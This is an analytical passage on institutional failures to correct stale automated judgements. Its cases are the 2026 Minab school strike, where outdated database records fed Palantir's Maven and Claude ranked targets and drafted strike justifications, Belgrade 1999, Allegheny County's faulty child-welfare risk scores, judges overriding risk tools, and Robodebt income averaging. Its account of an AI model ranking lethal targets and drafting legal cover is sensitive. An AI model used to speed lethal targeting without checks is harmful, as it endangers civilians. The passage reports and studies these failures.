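Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 180. The most detailed is the total of 156 that the general prosecutor in Minab gave in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys.

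Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon inquiry attributed more than 150 deaths to the strike, including at least 123 children. Early reports were higher, with Military Times citing UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reporting at least 175. The figure of 168 appears both as the number of children and as the number of people killed, so somebody may have confused the two. The prosecutor's count comes with a breakdown that adds up, but he is an official of a country at war with the United States.

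### Why the note never reached the target database

The military's authoritative record of foreign sites is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The analyst's 2019 note went into a different digital tool that had no link to MIDB, so her observation could reach the people choosing targets only if somebody copied it into MIDB by hand, and nobody did.

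The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with the more automated Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of its analysts.

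MARS might have linked the note to the target record, but only if its designers had connected it to the analyst's tool and decided what should happen when two entries conflict. A new database can also carry over errors from an old one. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both MIDB and MARS.

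The analyst noticed the change and wrote it down, so the first of the five steps succeeded. The second failed because her note did not reach those who owned the record. She may well have thought she had reported the change, since she had entered it in an official system. Public accounts do not include her agency or whether she could have edited MIDB herself.

The later reviews are harder to interpret. If the reviewers were looking at the MIDB entry, they reopened the judgement and failed to correct it, but if they worked in another system, their findings may have stopped where the 2019 note did. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, had already suggested that analysts either missed public information about the school or did not add it to the target database.

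### Warnings that commanders set aside

Commanders had another chance to reopen the record shortly before the war. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts on records that needed rechecking. A Bulgarian account of the CNN report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve any site with such an alert before it could go on the strike list. Commanders approved some of these sites anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

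If that is right, the software did what an aid to revision should do by flagging an old judgement that might no longer hold to someone with the power to stop and check. The failure came at the third step, reopening the decision, when the commanders disregarded a correct warning. This is the reverse of automation bias.

However, the alerts may not have been very informative. They warned that a record was old but did not indicate that this building had become a school. Much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which also relays the CNN report. If half the targets carried an alert, the alerts would have given a commander little help in finding the one record that was dangerously wrong. CNN's sources did not disclose how many targets carried one.

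Analysts had also updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, leaving fixed ones largely unverified. This order makes sense for locating targets, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but less sense for protecting civilians, because a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same.

### What Maven did

CENTCOM planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon project that American forces had tried in Somalia. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications. It also classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts plans of attack. Military Times reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which runs inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

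Accounts differ on how many targets the software supplied. Military Times writes that Maven generated hundreds of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. The journalist Katrina Manson estimates that they used Maven to strike about 10,000 targets in Iran, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*.

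These figures do not show what Maven did with the school. It may have recommended the site, moved it up the list, or merely displayed a record that planners had already chosen. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, has said that people made the final decisions on what to hit.

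Military Times also cites Pentagon data indicating that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. That weakness probably had little to do with the Minab strike, because the software could have recognised the school as a building and still carried the DIA's label for the building's use.

### Human error or reliance on AI?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had given Maven stale data. Semafor argued that an AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and had no inside knowledge of the strike, likewise told Military Times that it looked like an attack on the coordinates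 provided.

In September, Bloomberg reported that software had played a larger part. According to Hindustan Times's summary of that report, Pentagon investigators identified faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI as contributing causes. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

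These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Maven can have worked as designed while staff relied on it for a check it did not make. This would be an omission error, but it differs slightly from those in Skitka's flight simulation, where the aid was supposed to prompt people and sometimes failed to. By Palantir's account, Maven was not given the task of flagging old records, so the absence of a warning was no evidence that a record was current. Some staff apparently took it as clearance.

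Palantir's reply does not explain why staff expected the check. They may have misunderstood their training, or the display may have encouraged the expectation, since a ten-year-old label could look current beside live drone video. Public accounts do not cover what Palantir or the Pentagon told users about the system's limits. If whoever wrote the training material promised such a check, they would bear more of the responsibility.

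Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Staff who could see an alert that a record was out of date had no reason to infer from the lack of a warning in Maven that it was current. Perhaps the alerts appeared in a separate platform, or only senior commanders dealt with them. If the staff preparing the list saw the alerts, over-reliance on Maven explains little, and the commanders' decision to go ahead explains most of the failure. If they did not, the Pentagon had two systems with information about the record and had again failed to connect them.

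Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concedes that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers exercise judgement. This is plausible, because software that can prepare many targets at once can also carry many old mistakes into a strike plan. The Associated Press found that other targets hit on the same day also had features, visible from the air, that could have identified them as civilian sites. This suggests that Minab was not an isolated mistake, but it does not show that AI raised the error rate. That would require comparing the share of mistaken targets with the share in a similar campaign without Maven.

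### Tempo, vetting and staff cuts

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. American forces went on to hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

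The pace of the campaign helps explain why nobody caught the error just before the strike, but it cannot explain why the record was wrong, since staff had seven years to correct it after the analyst's note. The pace also depended partly on AI. Political leaders chose the size of the assault, but software made that choice easier by cutting hours of preparation to seconds. A slower campaign with the same software would have left more time for checks, while an equally fast one without it would have needed far more staff or even less checking.

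American doctrine includes an optional process, target vetting, for testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting.

Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery is common and that targeters should treat the first images and intelligence only as a starting point. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Vetting would have worked only if analysts followed that advice, because an analyst who checked the building against its own MIDB entry would have found that everything matched.

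The third possible cause is the Pentagon's cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. About 200 people once did this work, and former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the effort. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

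The cuts came too late to explain why the record went uncorrected. The entry for Minab stayed wrong throughout President Biden's term, even though the Pentagon expanded this work under him. The teams might still have caught the error in a last review, particularly one that looked for schools near military bases. But the published accounts include no example of a team removing a similar target from a strike list, so it is uncertain how much protection the cuts removed.

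Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. On that view, commanders had a duty to verify the old label, so it hardly matters to their responsibility whether it came from a clerk's database or a screen in Maven.

### Belgrade in 1999: the same kind of error without AI

American forces bombed a protected building because of faulty records long before they had Maven. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, they hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls' school* attributes that strike to outdated maps and poor intelligence techniques, which led the CIA to give the military wrong targeting data.

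George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that July that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office and had used a flawed method to locate it. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases the military used to validate targets contained its correct location. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target with colleagues before the strike, but it went ahead.

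In Belgrade, the CIA had the right street address for the office it meant to hit but put it at the wrong point on the map. In Minab, the location was right but the description of the building was out of date. Both times, the database lacked a change that anyone in the neighbourhood could have seen, and a doubt inside the intelligence agencies did not reach the people who could have stopped the strike.

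The same failure occurred on a shorter timescale in September 2016, when coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government forces whom planners had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. The Washington Times (2016) reports that an analyst had written "This can't be ISIS" in a classified chat room, but mission commanders saw the message only after they had approved the attack, just before the first bombs fell. The Pentagon launched Project Maven the following year.

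The US military also has a poor record of learning from such strikes. In an earlier investigation of American air strikes, The New York Times found hundreds of uncounted civilian deaths and described the military's lessons as "rarely learned". In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

AI is therefore not needed to explain the bad records and lost warnings at Minab. The software probably played a narrower role, making a very large first day of strikes possible and giving some staff reason to think that a person or a system had already checked the targets. The first effect is well documented, but the evidence for the second is officials' descriptions of a report that is not public.

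### An inquiry that commanders could not use

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. Noticing the mistake was therefore easy this time, but what followed was much slower.

Battle damage assessment has three phases. Analysts completed the first two within a week, establishing that American weapons had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out more fully what happened. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that nobody had ordered this phase by early July. Sources told him that skipping it after a noteworthy strike was unprecedented.

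A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside CENTCOM to investigate, and the official said that this inquiry replaced the third phase and could not run alongside it. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Another of Cohen's sources contradicted the first claim, saying that both reviews could have happened at once. The second claim fits what is known about the 2019 note.

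Cohen's sources thought the Pentagon was avoiding embarrassment. In 2025 a third-phase DIA assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and General Jeffrey Kruse, the DIA's director, later lost his job. After that, the agency had little incentive to volunteer another unwelcome review. As with the CIA analysts who wanted to reassess Iraq's weapons, the obstacle was how people who reopen a judgement are treated, and software played no part in it.

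The investigating general submitted a report in April. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM then restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid repeating the mistake. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

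By October, officials were saying that the report had been all but complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff it would stay unpublished at least until after the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. The Pentagon can delay the House deadline, because the 30 days start only when the Pentagon treats the investigation as complete.

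The Belgrade case suggests that the delay is a choice. Tenet publicly explained the embassy bombing to Congress within eleven weeks, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined several others. But China was a major power demanding an explanation, and Iran, a wartime enemy, was in no position to obtain one. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission added some outside pressure by finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, but its report is not binding.

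### The tools that re-review targets

While the Pentagon held back its findings, Palantir built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, a source told Bloomberg. The tools look for facts that would disqualify the target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". Some CENTCOM staff had wrongly believed Maven was already doing this.

Such a tool could plausibly have saved the school. It could have identified the school without the analyst's note, because the school had a website, a social media presence and a business listing. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to check. Software can do this for thousands of records, including fixed sites that analysts had left until last, and can repeat it whenever the public data changes.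 Such a tool is the clearest case so far of a decision aid that could strengthen revision, because it would bring up for review old judgements that no one had thought to question.

So far this is evidence only of what a tool might do. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many targets the new tools have flagged, how many flags were correct, or how many bad targets the tools missed. A fair test would run the tools on the target list of 27 February 2026, without giving them data on which sites later proved to be civilian. It would also need to count false alarms. If the tools flagged a tenth of a list of 1,000 and each flag took an analyst two hours to resolve, the checks would take 200 hours, and commanders in a hurry might again decide to skip them.

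CNN reports that commanders had already set aside one kind of automated warning, which is a reason for caution here. A flag such as "This site has a school's website at the same address" would be harder to dismiss than one based on a record's age, because the officer would have a specific conflict to resolve. But the rule that lets a senior officer approve a flagged target would matter as much as the quality of the flag. The Pentagon could require the officer to record what evidence resolved the conflict, so that a later inquiry could see whether anyone had checked.

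The tools may also lead staff to rely too much on Maven to catch stale data. Staff who relied on it for this before February were mistaken about what it did. Now it would catch stale data most of the time, so they would have more reason to skip their own check when no flag appears. A military site that had become a clinic with no website could go unflagged. The tools would also repeat the 2019 failure if they still cannot read the systems that hold analysts' notes, and no public account shows that the DIA has since connected those systems to MIDB.

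## Child-welfare screeners and judges who override risk scores

Before the Minab strike, commanders set aside an automated warning that turned out to be right. Staff can also set aside software that is wrong. A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was an unusually good place to test how well they do this, because for about two and a half years a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Researchers could compare how staff treated wrong scores and right ones.

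### The hotline and its score

When somebody in Allegheny County reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener gathers the details and recommends whether the county should investigate, which the office calls screening the report in or out. A supervisor makes the final decision. The hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). Screeners can look up each family in a database that links 21 sources, including jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. But the records contain hundreds of items, and a typical report takes only 30 to 60 minutes.

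The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the first version used one model to estimate the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and another to estimate the chance that the child would be reported again. The software ranked each estimate on a scale of twenty equal steps and showed the screener the highest number for any child in the report. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory" screen-in.

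The "mandatory" label was misleading because a supervisor could still approve a screen-out. In the tool's first full year, staff investigated 63% of the "mandatory" reports and 30% of low-scoring reports. The low-score investigations were not strictly overrides, because the first version made no recommendation below the "mandatory" level.

### Scores that were too low and scores that were too high

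The software looked up a family's records while the screener was working on the report, and some of these queries wrongly returned zero. A father with three earlier reports might appear to have none. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones, but Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that they tended to be too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained the scores the model should have produced and compared them with the scores screeners saw up to December 2017. They left out reports the county was legally required to investigate.

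| Reports after the tool's introduction | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label on the screen | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label on the screen by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated those whose score was too low at about twice the rate of the others, so they were not simply following the screen. The extra investigations appear to have been justified. Investigators, who cannot see the score, found that more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

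The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. In a fuller analysis also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 reports mistakenly labeled "mandatory". With so few reports, a true rate of 57% could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 42% to 72%, so the difference between 57% and 66% may be due to chance.

Fogliato and colleagues also asked whether a mistaken label made staff more likely to investigate. They estimated that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as for similar reports without the label, and investigators seemed to find less need in these families. Neither result met their strict threshold for statistical significance, but both are what automation bias would produce. Staff may therefore have followed mistaken labels less often than correct ones and still opened some needless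 investigations because of them.

The result for scores that were too low also needs careful interpretation, because the fault did not affect scores at random. It erased parts of families' histories, so it could distort the scores of families with a lot of history the most. Screeners could see the same history in the database and would have investigated many of these families without any score. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, screeners did not know about the fault. They made good decisions by using other information, without necessarily recognising that a particular score was wrong.

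De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons why staff did well. They could still consult the original records, and many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. It may also have helped that screeners entered the details of a report before they saw its score, so they could form their own view first, as in the aircraft test.

The second reason raises the question of how newer staff would cope. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived with colleagues who had started later. The newer staff followed the scores more closely, while the senior staff were far more likely to investigate overall. They found no evidence that either group was better at compensating for wrong scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but the newer screeners worked alongside people who had screened reports without the tool and could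 have learned from them.

### Why the fault lasted

Cheng and Chouldechova report that the wrong inputs continued until February 2019. The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that the county confirmed the problem had lasted more than two years. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues write in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that the tool's first version ended in November 2018. If both dates are right, the county fed some of the same bad data to the new model for two months or more.

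Fogliato and colleagues credit the county with discovering the fault, but it is unclear who noticed it or when. Staff may have known about it for a while before the inputs were corrected, so it went unnoticed for at most two and a half years.

In a survey during the tool's first months, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. (The percentages fit a group of about 18 people, so 11% would be two screeners.) Screeners responded by telling a supervisor, checking the records themselves or contacting technical staff, so at least some of them completed the first two of the five steps.

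The fault was hard to diagnose from the complaints. The screen showed a score without the data behind it, so a screener could not see that the software had counted no earlier reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop opening the records. Because the score was a prediction, a surprising score was not obviously a mistake. Screeners tended to attribute odd scores to the tool's inability to account for a family's circumstances, such as help that was already working. This explanation was sensible and probably often right, but it gave them no reason to suspect the database queries.

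More than 60% of the screeners rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Many had already searched them. Others reasoned that the score drew on the same records, as it should have, but it did not for the families affected by the fault.

Before launch, researchers confirmed that the county's data warehouse gave the same scores as their own system on historical records. That test may have missed the fault because it did not run the live queries. Child-welfare leaders then reviewed monthly quality reports, which evidently did not reveal the fault for a long time. The county also planned to let workers report scores that seemed wrong so that the research team could review them. This would have gathered scattered complaints in one place, but it was due by July 2018, almost two years after the tool went live.

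The screeners' skill may have helped hide the fault. If they had followed every low score, the families they wrongly dismissed would probably have come back to the hotline in numbers that somebody would have questioned. Instead, screeners made up for the missing records, so the decisions that managers reviewed looked reasonable. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests why an office should count its overrides and look for what they have in common, since an override corrects one case but doesn't stop the software from repeating the error.

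### After the county found the fault

No public account establishes whether the county reopened any decisions it had made with wrong scores. It could have found those decisions, because it kept the scores that staff had seen, and Cheng and Chouldechova worked with corrected scores for reports from December 2016 to July 2018. Someone could have compared the two and listed every family that staff had screened out after the "mandatory" label failed to appear.

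Such a review would help less here than in the benefits office with the faulty name-matching, which can repay what it owes. A two-year-old report reveals little about whether a child is safe today, and if a family was in serious trouble, somebody may well have called the hotline again. A needless investigation is harder to undo. The tool uses earlier reports as a predictor whether or not investigators substantiated them, and the county keeps even an unfounded report on file for a year and 120 days, so a mistaken label could help raise the family's next score.

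The families could not ask for a review themselves, because the county does not tell them their scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that a judge had once demanded a family's score and that the county had resisted. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, feared that sharing scores would discourage parents from seeking help. Larimer County in Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, planned to share them. A score alone would not have told a parent that a record was missing, but a lawyer who had the score could have asked how the county calculated it.

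The county did revise the tool itself. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the second version dropped the model that predicted further reports because repeated calls often came from custody disputes and were only weakly linked to serious abuse. Two other reasons were that the model over-represented Black children and that screening staff increasingly felt its high scores did not identify cases worth investigating. This was double-loop learning, since the county changed what the tool was meant to predict, partly because screeners disagreed with its scores.

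The same version made disagreeing with the highest scores take more work. The highest-risk reports, about 24% of the total, are now screened in by default, and a supervisor who wants to screen one out must justify it in writing. As in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the extra effort may discourage people from correcting the software, but it does leave the county with written reasons to study.

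The tool is still in use. Allegheny County's public page about it, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists the evaluations and mentions the county's help to other agencies considering such models. It does not mention the fault, which those agencies would benefit from knowing about.

### Overrides that restore the old pattern

Overrides can also restore the pattern of decisions that existed before the tool. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Allegheny staff screened in 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the tool was introduced, and 62% and 53% afterwards. If the county had investigated the same number of families strictly in order of score, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. Staff thus reduced a gap of 15 percentage points to nine, the same as before the tool. The researchers see this as a reason to keep people involved in the decision. However,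 the tool and the staff together did not narrow the original gap, and how much of it reflects bias and how much reflects need cannot be determined from these rates alone.

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It also made release without cash bail the default for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could override it. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

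The legislature had completed the last of the five steps by changing the rule for everyone, but judges then undid the change one defendant at a time. This failure did not come from deference to the software, which did not weaken anyone's capacity to revise. If judges had relied on it more, the reform would have stayed in place.

Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so the judges may have returned to their old habits partly in response to these results. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), another study of Kentucky, makes it harder to believe that this is the full explanation. As Cheng and Chouldechova summarise it, judges in whiter counties were more likely to accept the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. Judges also overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones,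 and racial disparities grew even though the recommendation was the same for both. If judges had only been responding to missed court dates, their overrides should not have varied in this way.

Judges also notice mistaken releases more easily than unnecessary detentions. A judge may read in the newspaper that a released defendant has committed a crime, but nobody can point to the detained defendants who would have caused no trouble. A court that drifts back towards detention will therefore see fewer of its mistakes, even if it doesn't make fewer.

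Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compares Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, and Albright argues that this is because a judge who follows one is less likely to be blamed if the defendant reoffends. The finding is consistent with Stevenson's if the recommendation mattered mostly in borderline cases and judges decided the rest by habit. Protection from blame might make judges more willing to admit that a release was a mistake, since the mistake is not wholly theirs, but it might also give them less reason to learn from it.

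Judges in other courts have been just as selective in overriding risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) describes research in Virginia, where judges using a risk score gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. The tool also treated youth as a risk factor, but the judges declined to give young defendants the longer sentences it implied.

A Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite provides something close to a baseline for how officials treat wrong advice without machine learning, because people had made the errors in the sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too short and to discount those that were mistakenly too long. Allegheny's screeners seem to have erred in the opposite direction, since they were good at catching scores that were too low. That may be because hotline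 staff fear missing a child in danger, whereas Maryland's judges may have been content with a shorter sentence.

### A tool that Pennsylvania judges ignored

Almost nobody in Pennsylvania's courts uses the state's risk assessment tool for sentencing. A 2010 state law ordered the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission to build the tool for judges, and the commission introduced it in July 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, then sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk of a new conviction within three years. For those at low or high risk, it advises the judge to get more information, usually a pre-sentence report from the probation department. The hope was that judges would then find more people suited to alternatives to prison.

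Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "a non-thing". Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and they probably knew more about risk assessment than most. This makes the result more convincing, because less interested judges are unlikely to have used the tool more. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

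Pruss found that even judges who strongly supported risk assessment thought little of this tool, so algorithm aversion does not explain their low opinion of it. The causes were organisational. Counties had their own long-standing customs about when to order a pre-sentence report, judges were poorly informed about the tool, and the commission had stripped it down after years of protest. An earlier version showed judges where a defendant's score fell relative to other people's, but the final version displays only "Additional Information" or "NA".

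The commission had listened to its critics more than most agencies do. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. It removed the most controversial features one at a time and stopped predicting rearrest, which reflects where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. But it gave probation departments no extra staff for the additional reports, though probation officers had warned that they were already overwhelmed. And while it could change the tool's features, it could not drop the tool, because the law required one.

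An outside audit in 2019 checked the tool's accuracy and fairness, and led the commission to raise the threshold for high risk and leave out a scale for violent crime. But the audit's projections assumed that judges would follow every recommendation. The auditors might have found the problem earlier if they had asked a few judges how they would respond to the words "Additional Information".

A tool that officials ignore does no harm through deference, but it does not help anyone find past mistakes either. Pruss mentions that it may also create extra work for probation staff and lengthen waits in jail before sentencing. Rules that require a person to review automated advice, as with Spain's VioGén system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, guard against deference but do nothing to stop officials from ignoring the advice.

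### Advice that fits what staff already think

The studies of courts cover simple scoring tools and decisions that are mostly several years old. There is little newer field evidence. *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann et al., 2026) notes that it has been difficult to study decisions that involve both a worker's expertise and a machine-generated score. As a result, it argues, theories of government by algorithm focus more on inequality across whole populations than on what staff do with a particular score.

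In a randomised trial, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025) gave some child-protection workers access to an algorithm's score and withheld it from others. Children whose cases went to workers with the score had fewer hospital visits for injuries, even though the workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. This is good evidence that staff can make better first decisions with an algorithm's score. The trial does not show what happens after a wrong decision. Studying that would require following the screened-out families and recording who noticed the mistake.

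Staff who are free to depart from a score may use it mainly when it matches their own judgment, which researchers call selective adherence. Cheng and Chouldechova cite an experiment in which judges who received a risk assessment gave harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. The judges apparently held the same information against only the poorer defendants.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested the idea directly. Participants received advice about people, which they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, much as in the aircraft test. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group,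 and the source of the advice made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to bias. If so, public embarrassment had changed how officials handled advice, at least for a while and at least when they knew researchers were watching. But civil servants may always have been more careful than the general public, and there was no earlier test of them for comparison.

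Selective adherence would be a particular problem for software that rechecks old decisions. An official who made or approved a decision presumably believed it was right, so she would readily accept a message that the file is in order and look for reasons to doubt a message about a mistake. Allegheny's screeners had an easier task because they were judging new families and had no earlier decision of their own to defend.

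## Benefit debts in Australia and fraud findings in Michigan

Allegheny's screeners could open a family's records and disagree with a wrong score. Benefit staff in Australia and Michigan had much less chance to do so, because their governments had automated whole stages of the work. Australia used a programme, which critics named Robodebt, to calculate debts and demand repayment from people who had received welfare benefits. Michigan used software to accuse unemployed workers of fraud and impose penalties. Most decisions in both programmes were automated, so deference by caseworkers explains little of what went wrong.

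### How averaging turned irregular pay into a debt

In Australia, the Department of Human Services paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. People who worked while receiving a benefit had to report their earnings each fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income.

Human Services also obtained tax office data on what each employer had paid a person over a year, or over the period of employment the employer had given. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou 2024), a speech by the judge who then led the tribunal for benefit appeals, explains how Robodebt used this data. If the tax figures suggested that a recipient had earned more than she had reported, she had to explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, or the department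 rejected her explanation, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her income for each one. It then recalculated her benefit, demanded repayment of the excess and added a 10% "recovery fee".

Suppose a student is at university from July to December, earning nothing and receiving a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. From January to June she works full time for A$1,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her employer has kept her on its books as a casual worker since the previous summer, so it reports A$13,000 for the whole tax year. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight, which is simpler than the real rates. Averaging the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$500 in each.

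| Per fortnight | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | None claimed |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | A$450 | None claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | A$150 | None |

The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$1,950 and, with the fee, demands A$2,145. The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

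Averaging is harmless for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits are casual workers or students. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The student could cancel the debt by producing her payslips, but the demand might arrive five years later, and nobody had told her to keep them. Previously, a compliance officer would have examined her file and could have used legal powers to get the figures from her employer. Officers had seldom averaged income, and when they did, the recipient often agreed that the result was accurate.

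The earlier practice also limited the number of mistakes, because staff reviewed only about 20,000 discrepancies for each financial year. Robodebt's first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, about 14 times as many per year. These figures come from *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the advocacy group Self Employed Australia's online collection of extracts from the inquiry's report.

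### Legal advice that never reached Cabinet

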